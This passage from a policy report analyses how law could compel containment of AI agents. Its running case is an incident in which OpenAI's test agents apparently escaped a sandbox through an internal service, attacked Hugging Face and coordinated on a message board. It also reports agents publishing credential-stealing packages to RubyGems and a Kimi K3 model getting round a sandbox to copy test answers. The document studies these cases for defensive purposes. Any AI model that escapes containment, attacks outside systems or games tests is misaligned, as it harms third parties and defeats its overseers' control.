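If a report was due, OpenAI had to send it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, which would make the deadline August 4. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have expired on July 23. Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer learns facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these deadlines.

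The report could have been very short, because California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would not have had to mention the warnings its staff received in May and June, which matter most for judging its containment. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 does not authorise the Office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The public would not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law.

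In response, a California executive order directs state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like this one. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or attacking a computer on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. This would be a considerable improvement, because a company can establish within hours that an agent escaped but may never be able to say confidently how much the escape raised the risk of a catastrophe.

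Arnold and Llerena do not examine whether OpenAI broke its own framework. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a governance framework in May, designed to match the three state laws. To find a violation of SB 53, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's published commitments with how it ran the July tests. A promise to monitor all high-risk testing would help the investigator more than a promise to use a sandbox, because OpenAI had a sandbox but left its automatic monitors off.

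### The same breach under EU rules

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but it is debatable whether the AI Act required this. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and the Institute for Law & AI explains that "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. California's definition of property expressly includes intangible property, which would cover data, but this makes little difference because the damage has to exceed $1 billion.

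The Commission tries to fill this gap in its guidelines by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Institute argues that this phrase covers attacks by the model as well as the more obvious case of attacks on it, because the guidelines give "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, as an example. The code of practice supports this view by requiring signatories to report when their model's involvement led, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The case for a duty is therefore fairly strong for OpenAI, which signed the code, but weaker for a company that did not. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts.

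The case for a duty to report also depends on the fact that OpenAI happened to release GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Institute reasons that Sol's part in the attack brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the research model in its report because a report without it would omit the model most responsible. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

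Other incidents suggest the July report is poor evidence that the duty works. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. Fear of punishment should matter less, because the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

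### Computer intrusion law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would have committed a crime. When an AI agent does the same thing, it is hard to decide whose state of mind counts.

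CFAA offences generally require intent, and OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice programs. Some agents wrote in their notes that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but an agent is not a legal person, and a court would have to decide whether its notes could prove what the company intended. The warnings in May and June are better evidence against OpenAI because they could show that staff knew of a serious risk and carried on. But that would be recklessness, which is usually not enough to prove intentional access.

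*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability for an autonomous agent's actions as an open question. The Institute for Law & AI thinks there is a plausible argument for applying the CFAA and wants prosecutors to test it. It also wants Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through their agents. This would give companies a reason to take early warnings seriously, without making them criminals whenever a carefully built sandbox fails.

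Courts have started to consider AI agents in a different setting. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent browses websites for its users, and a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. A later decision favoured Perplexity. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the court held that, on those facts, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. The firm adds that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI communicates with the outside server.

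This reasoning would probably not help OpenAI much, because no customer had sent the agents to Hugging Face. It may matter more to ordinary deployers. If the retailer's analyst asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website, a court might regard the analyst as the person accessing the site. But if the agent then broke into the supplier's private database on its own, the court would find it much harder to attribute the break-in to the analyst.

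### Negligence

None of the three state laws lets a victim sue under it, so Hugging Face would have to rely on general law. To win a negligence claim in the US, it would typically have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Lack of care would be the easiest part to prove. OpenAI had warnings in May and June and kept testing. It could reply that nobody knew about the flaws the agents used. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could find and exploit flaws, so a court might well decide that the company should have foreseen this kind of escape.

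The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, when the defendant injured nobody and damaged no property. Hugging Face's known costs were mostly for rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Courts disagree on whether tampering with servers and data counts as property damage, and a victim with a small loss may decide the question is too expensive to litigate.

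Negligence law still gives developers some reason to contain their models, because a company that ignores an obvious precaution may have to pay for the harm that results. But negligence law cannot require an inspection before a test, and if an agent escapes and does no damage, nobody has a claim.

The table sets out what each of these rules contributes and what a containment mandate would have to add.

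| Rule | Main duty | Is internal testing covered? | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Probably, since the framework must address internal use | The developer chooses its own containment measures; most reports require injury or catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Partly; incident reports must say whether internal use was involved | The same narrow definition of an incident |
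| Illinois' SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Probably, on the same basis as in California | Auditors check compliance with a plan that may not require isolation |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes for models on the EU market; uncertain for purely internal ones | No express isolation rule; unclear whether attacks by a model count as serious incidents |
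| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Do not intentionally access computers without authorisation | Yes, if a test reaches an outsider's computer | Recklessness is usually not enough; no duty to take precautions |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care to avoid harming others | Yes, if a test causes harm | Victims must discover the harm and sue; financial loss may not qualify |

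## What compulsory containment in biology laboratories shows

Laws on frontier AI let developers choose how tightly to isolate a dangerous model. In biology, some laboratories have been required for decades to contain the organisms they work on, while others have followed the same practices voluntarily.

Biologists contain organisms with sealed cabinets, filtered air, protective clothing, treated waste and locked doors. American laboratories arrange these measures into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, and its staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. The manual that describes the levels is advisory. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), an overview for the US Congress, covers the manual alongside two binding regimes, the NIH Guidelines and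 the Select Agent Program. Britain has a third kind of regime for genetically modified organisms.

### Three ways to compel containment

| | NIH Guidelines | Select Agent Program | UK Contained Use Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Institutions that take NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA | Anyone in the US who holds, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin, with exceptions for diagnostic laboratories | Anyone who works with genetically modified organisms in containment |
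| How the level is chosen | The lead scientist assesses the risk and a committee at the institution reviews it | The government lists the agents; the laboratory proposes matching precautions and officials check them | The laboratory puts its own work in one of four classes, each with a matching level |
| Who inspects | Mainly the institution itself | Federal inspectors | The Health and Safety Executive |
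| What follows a breach | Loss of grants, or closer control of later work | Suspension, loss of registration, civil penalties or prosecution | An order to improve or stop, or prosecution |

In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary precautions for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued its first guidelines on this work in 1976. NIH (2024) is the current version. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), compliance is mandatory for every institution with NIH funding for such research. Some experiments, including certain deliberate transfers of drug resistance, need approval from both NIH and the local committee before they begin.

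After a breach of the NIH Guidelines, NIH can suspend or end a grant, or require its approval before later work begins, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. North Dakota State University's *Maintaining compliance with NIH Guidelines* warns that the university could lose NIH funding for all its recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research because of one non-compliant study, whoever funded that study. Colleagues therefore have a reason to care about each other's precautions. But a similar funding condition would have little influence on the largest AI developers, because they raise their money from investors and customers.

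The Select Agent Program closes that gap for the most dangerous organisms. Congress strengthened the law after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the program has operated since 2003 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register, even if it has never received a public grant. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, usually return for a full review every three years, and may arrive unannounced. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access.

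A laboratory normally has 30 days to correct a serious problem found by inspectors, or can agree a longer plan with deadlines and progress reports. If there is an immediate danger, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend work with one agent, in one room or by one scientist, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. It can also suspend or revoke the laboratory's whole registration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis for civil money penalties* sets maximum penalties of $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

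The UK rules first require laboratories to judge the risk of their own work. Under *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* (2014), class 1 work presents no or negligible risk and needs containment level 1, class 2 work presents low risk and needs level 2, and so on up to high-risk work in class 4. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells laboratories to assess each activity separately. They must consider whether the organism could cause disease, make a treatment ineffective, establish itself in the environment or pass its genes to other organisms.

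The laboratory's own risk assessment is subject to checks. From class 2 upwards, the Contained Use Regulations require the laboratory to take advice on the assessment from a genetic modification safety committee. It must also notify the regulator of its premises before using them. Work in classes 3 and 4 cannot start without the regulator's written consent. According to the regulations' explanatory note, the regulator must examine the notifications it receives, and the laboratory must report an accident immediately. If the risk assessment shows that an emergency plan is needed, the laboratory must write one before work begins.

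### What 196 inspections and 273 releases show

At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held Select Agent registrations. In its annual report for that year, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counts 196 inspections, 273 reported releases, nine losses and no thefts. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one organisation to investigators for a possible civil penalty over its inventory and records.

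A "release" here includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, even if the pathogen never leaves the building. In 2024 laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people after such events. Nobody fell ill, and nothing spread to the surrounding community.

This threshold is much lower than those in the AI laws. Most of California's reporting categories for AI require injury or catastrophe. If the Select Agent Program had waited for an illness, it would have received no reports for 2024. Instead, it learned of 273 failures of a barrier or procedure. An AI regulator wanting similar information would ask for reports of any unauthorised connection out of a sandbox, whether or not the AI agent used it.

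The figures also bear on the worry that penalties discourage candour. None of the 273 reports led to a suspension, and the year's single referral was about paperwork. A laboratory that reports a needlestick can reasonably expect help rather than a fine, whereas hiding one is a violation. But self-reporting does not always prevent a penalty. *Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of settlements from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, shows that a Wisconsin university paid $40,000 in 2009 even though it had told CDC about its own unapproved experiments.

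It is hard to say how much the program contributed to the good health record, because nobody knows how many accidents the same laboratories would have had without it, and the program counts only reported accidents. Its independence is also open to question. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reports that a year-long investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found safety lapses and a lack of independent oversight. The government is partly inspecting itself, since federal laboratories hold 13% of registrations.

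Most of the exposures also happened in unregistered laboratories, which submitted 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention. These are typically hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where someone may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and find out afterwards that it contained a listed organism. Precautions that depend on knowing the organism come too late for these workers. The figures are not evidence that registration makes laboratories safer, because registered and unregistered laboratories do different work.

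### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker cleaning aerosol equipment at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness, and CDC learned of it late. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), infections at the laboratory became public because the Sunshine Project, a small non-profit in Austin, obtained documents about them through freedom of information requests. CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all work with listed agents on June 30, 2007, about 16 months after the *Brucella* infection.

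The university agreed to pay $1 million in February 2008, the program's largest penalty up to then. Federal investigators had alleged more than a dozen violations, including failures to report exposures, train staff and correct problems that annual inspections had already found. At $500,000 per violation, the penalties could have exceeded $6 million. Like every laboratory that has settled such a case, the university did not admit liability.

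The closure probably did more than the payment to change the university's mind. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* (2008) reports that Texas A&M had proposed paying $10,000 the previous September. By February the laboratory had been shut for nearly eight months, and the university held an $18 million federal grant for research on bioterrorism agents. Its new president said she had offered $1 million so that work could resume sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). That was a small sum compared with the $570 million the university spent on research each year. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that it would deter other institutions and thought the publicity had hurt more than the fine.

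Later penalties have been smaller. Nine settlements that HHS OIG announced between 2009 and 2022 ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, and almost all concerned unapproved people, transfers or experiments, or poor records. The largest, in HHS OIG's *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017), involved a person without clearance who had access to listed agents. Only HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000* (2014) mentions containment procedures that did not match the risk. An investigator can prove from a register that someone lacked clearance, but has to judge whether a laboratory's precautions were adequate. Enforcement of an AI mandate could likewise come to focus on missing forms more than weak sandboxes, unless the law defines some of the technical requirements in terms of facts that an inspector can check.

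### Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out near Pirbright in Surrey. Laboratories on the Pirbright site were using the same strain. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, worked there with small amounts of live virus, while Merial, a private company, grew far larger quantities to make vaccine.

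The Health and Safety Executive and an independent team led by the microbiologist Brian Spratt both investigated. Neither could prove how the virus got out, but both thought the drains were the most likely route. Waste water carried live virus from the laboratories towards the institute's final treatment plant. The pipes were old and leaky, and heavy rain that July probably helped bring virus to the surface, where construction vehicles picked up contaminated soil and took it off the site. People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work, but the organisations involved had not settled who would pay for it.

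Laboratories needed a government licence to work with foot-and-mouth virus under animal disease rules, which are separate from the regulations on genetically modified organisms. The leak at Pirbright was therefore a failure of compulsory containment. Defra, the agriculture department, issued the licences, inspected the laboratories and was also one of the institute's main customers. A later review by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over inspections, and the government accepted.

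Nobody was prosecuted because Surrey County Council, which enforced the animal disease rules locally, decided it did not have enough evidence. Two organisations had used the same strain, their waste ran through shared pipes, and investigators had identified a probable route but could not prove it. A criminal court would have needed to know which organisation had broken which licence condition, and whether that breach released the virus. Some farmers whose animals never caught the disease sued over income they lost to movement restrictions, but the High Court rejected their negligence claims in 2009 because the loss was purely financial. Hugging Face could meet the same obstacle in an American court.

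### Where the comparison with AI holds

A developer knows more about its planned test than a regulator does, just as a laboratory knows more about its own experiment. It therefore makes sense to let the developer classify the test first, as UK laboratories do with their experiments. But the developer may choose a low class to save time. The British rules guard against this by requiring committee advice, notification and, for the riskiest work, consent. A law that let AI developers classify their own tests without those checks would leave them in roughly the same position as California law does now.

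Because containment requirements are graded by level, only a few laboratories carry the heaviest burden. Of the 230 organisations in the Select Agent Program, 181 had approval for work at level 3 and only eight for level 4. If legislators can define similar levels for AI, the retailer's sales agent could run without the precautions needed for a test of hacking ability.

The shared drains at Pirbright closely resemble the open internet connection in the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic. In both cases, a route out crossed the boundary between two organisations, and each could assume the other was dealing with it. A containment law could require the parties to name one organisation as responsible for each shared connection before a test starts. This would take little effort, and a prosecutor would then know who was responsible, something nobody could settle at Pirbright.

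### Where it fails

A list of regulated pathogens is workable because a pathogen such as the anthrax bacterium is as dangerous this year as it was last year, and a laboratory that orders it knows what it is getting. According to CDC, the government chooses human pathogens for the list by weighing their effects on health, how contagious they are, how they spread and whether treatments or vaccines exist. It must review the list at least every two years. AI developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so a list of named models would be out of date most of the time.

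A developer may also not know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it. The test results determine how much isolation the model needs, but the developer has to choose the isolation before running the test. Diagnostic laboratories face a similar problem whenever they receive an unknown sample, and these laboratories account for most of the exposures reported in the United States. European law on genetically modified organisms, from which the British regulations derive, sensibly requires a laboratory that is unsure of the right class to apply the stricter protective measures until it has evidence that weaker ones are enough. For AI, that would mean testing a new model as though it were highly capable and relaxing the isolation once the results justified it.

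Besides controlling listed organisms, the Select Agent Program requires prior approval for certain experiments because of what they might create, such as a listed organism that resists a drug used against it. The program received only two requests for such experiments in 2024 and approved both. An AI regulator would face far more cases if it reviewed every training run that might produce a dangerous ability, so prior approval would not scale easily.

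Software is also much harder to track than pathogens. A laboratory can count its vials and must obtain approval before sending one elsewhere. Even so, eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying material without updating the inventory. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. A thief needs a laboratory and some skill to grow more of a pathogen, but only a computer with enough storage to copy a model. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, no regulator can recall it.

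The paperwork required by a biological register would suit AI testing badly. In 2024 the Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, including 551 changes to the work laboratories were doing. One organisation applied for registration in 2019 and received it in 2024. Developers constantly revise their tests, so requiring approval for each revision would either stop much of the work or make approval a formality. It would be more practical to register the test environment and the kinds of test allowed in it, and to require new approval only when the developer wants to weaken the isolation or run a more dangerous kind of test.

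The most serious difference is that an AI agent can search its containment for flaws, as OpenAI's did, and a virus cannot. Engineers can measure how well a laboratory filter stops particles of a given size, and the result will still hold next year if someone maintains the filter. But a sandbox that held one model may fail against the next, even if the sandbox's code has not changed. A certificate for a sandbox should therefore name the most capable model it covers and lapse when the developer wants to test a stronger one.

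## Defining what must be contained, and how tightly

British laboratories classify each piece of work before they choose its precautions. A containment mandate for AI similarly needs a trigger, which determines whether a test or deployment falls under the law, and a standard that any covered test or deployment must meet.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has proposed a short definition of what must be contained and how tightly. In September 2026 Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues wrote for the EFF that a developer or deployer whose test or task is highly likely to harm third parties should run it in a properly sandboxed and monitored environment. They want new legislation to address "immediate, demonstrated risks" rather than predicted ones. The EFF's November framework, by McKinney and Python, has the same emphasis.

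The proposal is sensible, but drafters would have to decide how to judge the likelihood of harm. OpenAI believed in July that its sandbox was sound, so it could have argued that its test was unlikely to harm anyone and that the duty did not apply. The law should therefore require companies to judge the danger as if there were no sandbox, as biologists classify a virus by what it could do outside the lab. The law should also define "properly", because companies will otherwise use their own definitions.

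### Four triggers

The EFF's proposal bases the containment requirement on the activity. Other proposals base it on a model's measured abilities, the computing power used to train it, or the permissions an agent holds.

| Trigger | A deployment it catches | A deployment it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activity | OpenAI's July test of hacking skill | A coding agent fixing a routine bug with a key to live customer records |
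| Measured ability | A model with proven hacking skill that a shop uses to answer customers | A new model on the day before its first hacking test |
| Training compute | A frontier model that only its developer's staff can use | A cheaply trained model that someone has equipped with hacking tools |
| Permissions | A sales agent that can change prices as well as read them | A hacking test on a machine that everyone wrongly believes is offline |

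The main advantage of requiring containment only for certain activities is that it exempts most uses of AI. This works well for hacking tests, whose purpose makes the danger obvious, but less well when the danger comes from something incidental to the task. Few people think of fixing a bug as hazardous, for example, so few would ask whether the agent doing it could also delete customer records.

The open letter that Hinton and Bengio signed defines its scope by ability, covering models that can find and exploit software flaws. According to InfoCom, the signatories also want an international body to set containment standards and organisations to record and later publish containment failures. Ability is closer to the danger than computing power is, but measuring it requires a test that is itself dangerous. A fixed score would also make a poor legal threshold. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI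 used in July, contained impossible tasks, so a statute that named a pass mark on it would have relied on a flawed test.

Before training starts, developers know roughly how much computing power they will use, so a compute trigger can apply before anyone has tested the model. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much computing power without crossing that threshold. The draft also leaves open whether officials should use the price at the time of training or the current price, so a model that was covered at first might fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to revise the definition every year, taking account of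 what the models can do.

Models that are cheap to train are harder for this trigger to catch. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million hours of chip time for the main training of V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024. Even at $10 an hour, that comes to about $28 million, well under the bill's threshold.

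Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that the strictness of the rules should depend on a system's permissions. He would apply light rules to an assistant that summarises memos and much heavier ones to an agent that can run code, spend money or change infrastructure. His best point is that regulators can observe a system's permissions more easily than its intelligence, because it "either can or cannot reach a protected database".

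Companies do not always know what their AI systems can reach. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, but they were connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to reach only one internal service, but they got from there to Hugging Face. A law that based the duty to contain a system on its permissions would have to define those permissions by what the system can reach in practice, and require someone to check.

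Tests and everyday deployments need different triggers. For tests, the best starting point is the activity, with a presumption that any new model above a compute threshold is dangerous until its developer has evidence otherwise. For everyday deployments, permissions are more useful, because a deployer such as the retailer can list what its agent may do but can't measure the model's hacking ability.

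### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on September 9, 2026, is concerned largely with permissions. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write standards for controlling AI agents. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would cover how an organisation can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and withdraw an agent's access at any moment. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds tamper-proof logs to the list and reports that NIST would have a year to finish.

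For most companies these standards would be voluntary. Gottheimer's office describes them as a requirement for federal agencies and contractors, while Axios says only that the bill "would push for" contractors bidding for new work to meet them. Either way, the bill belongs with contract conditions on the scale from voluntary to mandatory.

Detailed standards can look stricter than they are. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance may explain a practice more fully than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. NIST's standards could gain force later if Congress made them compulsory, or if courts used them to decide what reasonable care means. That would take years, and the standards would not exist until a year after the bill passed.

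The bill would also do little about escapes from tests. The sponsors' summary covers finding, identifying and monitoring agents, but not isolating them. Verified identities help a company recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to present credentials naming OpenAI. Real-time monitoring is more relevant, since OpenAI had left its automatic monitors off. However, the bill would have required monitoring only if OpenAI was a federal contractor and the standards applied to its internal tests.

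### Three ways to write the standard

A law can require a particular technique, a particular result, or a documented safety process. The sample clauses below show how each would have applied to the July breach. "Operator" means whichever party the law makes responsible.

A clause that prescribes a technique might read:

> During a covered test, the operator shall keep the test environment disconnected from the internet and from any machine that has an internet connection. The operator shall place all necessary software inside the environment before the test begins.

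This clause would have outlawed OpenAI's setup because the internal software service could itself reach the internet. If the clause had banned only a direct internet connection, the setup would have complied and the agents would still have escaped.

Current federal guidance might not have ruled out the setup either. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents, which the government now calls "super intelligence" or SI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should restrict agents to a strict list of permitted addresses and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's environment had such a list, with one entry. If Congress had made this practice law before July, both OpenAI's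 compliance and Hugging Face's safety would have depended on how well OpenAI monitored that one service.

Techniques also go out of date. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. A legislature that accepts both points should require isolation in the statute and let a regulator revise the technical details.

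A clause that prescribes a result leaves the method to the company:

> The operator shall ensure that a system under test makes no connection outside the test environment unless the operator has authorised that connection in writing.

OpenAI would have broken this rule in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and again in July. Nobody would have needed to argue about whether the sandbox was well designed. The clause refers to connections rather than harm because even a connection that hurts nobody shows that the sandbox failed, and the next model might use the same opening to do something worse. For example, InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the limits of a test sandbox and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

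The drawback is that an inspector cannot confirm before a test that nothing will get out. The operator would also be in breach if an agent used a flaw that no careful engineer could have found. Just Security notes that OpenAI did not intend the escape and had taken steps to prevent it, but neither would be a defence under this wording. A legislature could excuse operators who took every reasonable precaution, but the clause would then be less simple, because a court would have to decide what was reasonable.

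Another option is to require the sandbox to pass a trial attack first. The federal practices recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. But an attack by a weaker model than the one under test would prove little, and an attack by the same model would need its own secure sandbox. The agencies recognise this difficulty and advise using AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

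A process clause regulates how the company makes decisions:

> Before a covered test, the operator shall list every route out of the test environment and name a person responsible for each. If an alert reveals unauthorised activity, the operator shall stop the test and may resume it only after a named executive confirms in writing that staff have removed the cause.

Listing the routes would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's internal service. The rule on alerts would have been more useful because it would have stopped the test after the June 27 alert. A weaker clause, allowing the test to resume once someone had explained the alert, would have changed nothing, because responders had already traced the alert to the agents' message board. The sample clause would have required OpenAI to shut down the message board before resuming the test. The executive would also have known about the board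 in early July, when the team that rebuilt the overloaded service did not know about it.

The federal practices similarly call for senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes, and for operators to check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends standards for how AI companies organise themselves, because controls protect people only if companies adopt them. But a company can produce excellent paperwork and still make bad decisions. For example, an executive who has to sign many confirmations each week may not read them.

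The strongest standard would combine the clauses. An inspector can check whether a machine is offline and its monitors are running, so the law can prescribe those techniques. Responding to an alert takes judgement, so it is better governed by a process rule that makes stopping the default. The result clause is most useful as a test for when a company must report a failure, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the sandbox.

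### Three tiers in practice

Suppose the law has three tiers, a company runs a customer-service agent and a coding agent, and a developer runs a hacking test. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Tier 1: customer-service agent | Tier 2: coding agent | Tier 3: hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Answers questions and refunds up to $50 | Writes and runs code on a copy of the company's software | Attacks practice programs with the model's refusals turned off |
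| Network | The order system only | A short list of approved software sources | None |
| Credentials | Access to the current customer's orders | A temporary key to the copy, and none to the live product | None that work outside the test |
| Human approval | For refunds above $50 | Before code enters the live product | Before the test starts and after any alert |
| Monitoring | A log, with a daily limit on total refunds | A log, with automatic alerts for blocked connections | Automatic monitors and a person on duty throughout |
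| Response to a problem | End the conversation and pass it to a person | Suspend the agent and cancel its key | Stop every agent in the test |

The customer-service agent is in the lightest tier because it can do little, even though it is the most exposed to strangers. ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, warns that anyone who can give a model input can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk. A customer might persuade the agent that every order arrived broken. The company should therefore assume that someone will eventually manipulate the agent, and limit what they can gain. With only a $50 limit per refund, 1,000 fraudulent conversations would cost the company $50,000. Adding a daily limit of $2,000 would cap the loss at that amount until someone reviewed the account.

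Legislators should be careful about borrowing definitions for this tier. The federal practices define an "SI control incident" as significant action that the agent's operator did not instruct, but they exclude action that an adversary instructed. That exclusion makes sense for studying how models behave on their own. In a containment law, it would leave out the customer-service agent that was manipulated into leaking customers' data, even though the leak harms those customers just as much.

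The coding agent needs some network access because software depends on components that other people publish. Its main protection is the separation between the copy and the live product. If the company lets the agent release code without approval, the agent should move to a stricter tier, whatever model it runs on. The same applies if someone asks it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, since it would then be doing much the same work as in the hacking test. As a simple rule, the most dangerous thing an agent is allowed to do should determine its tier.

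A regulator might try to define the tiers with a scoring scheme, such as the seven-layer one that TechRadar describes. TechRadar's list of other frameworks offers few alternatives. A Cloud Security Alliance framework grades agents' autonomy in four stages, from "Intern" to "Principal", and a RAND framework sets five levels of protection against the theft of model weights, but neither measures whether a sandbox will contain an agent. Scoring layers separately could also mislead. If the operating system blocks every address except one internal service, the network layer may earn a high score even though agents can still escape through a flaw in that service. This is why Tier 3 has no permitted service.

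Tiers also need a rule about groups, as the July agents' message board showed. A company might split a powerful agent into several weaker ones that pass work to one another, each in a light tier. The law should treat agents that can communicate with one another as a single system, and assess that system with all their permissions combined.

### Whether isolation makes agents useless

A containment mandate that required disconnecting agents from everything would remove much of the reason to use them, because companies pay for agents that can act on real systems. A coding agent without access to software sources cannot build most modern programs, and a customer-service agent that cannot see orders can only give general information, such as the returns policy.

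Grading the duty answers most of this objection. In the example above, only the hacking test loses its network connection, and the practice programs it attacks can sit inside the sandbox. The other two agents keep the access their ordinary work needs. Tsipursky argues in Common Dreams that strong safeguards even speed up adoption, because they make organisations more willing to trust agents. His evidence is weak, since he relies on his own experience as a consultant and offers no figures, but a company would plausibly hand more work to an agent whose worst mistake costs $2,000.

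The reply is less convincing for agents that need broad access and have dangerous abilities. A research agent may have to follow links to sites nobody listed in advance. A security agent may have to probe a live network, because a copy would not contain the same mistakes. Each restriction stops these agents from doing some of their work. The law could let them stay connected under closer monitoring, with written permission from the owner of any system they probe. This is less safe than isolation, and legislators should say so when they allow it.

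Containment would defeat the purpose of some deployments. According to Just Security, organisations will inevitably use highly capable AI expressly for offensive cyber operations, whose purpose is to enter someone else's computer. A tier system cannot make such an agent both isolated and useful. A legislature would have to decide separately who may carry out these operations, and write the containment law so that a company cannot escape its duties by calling a badly run test an offensive operation.

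### Exemptions for safety testing

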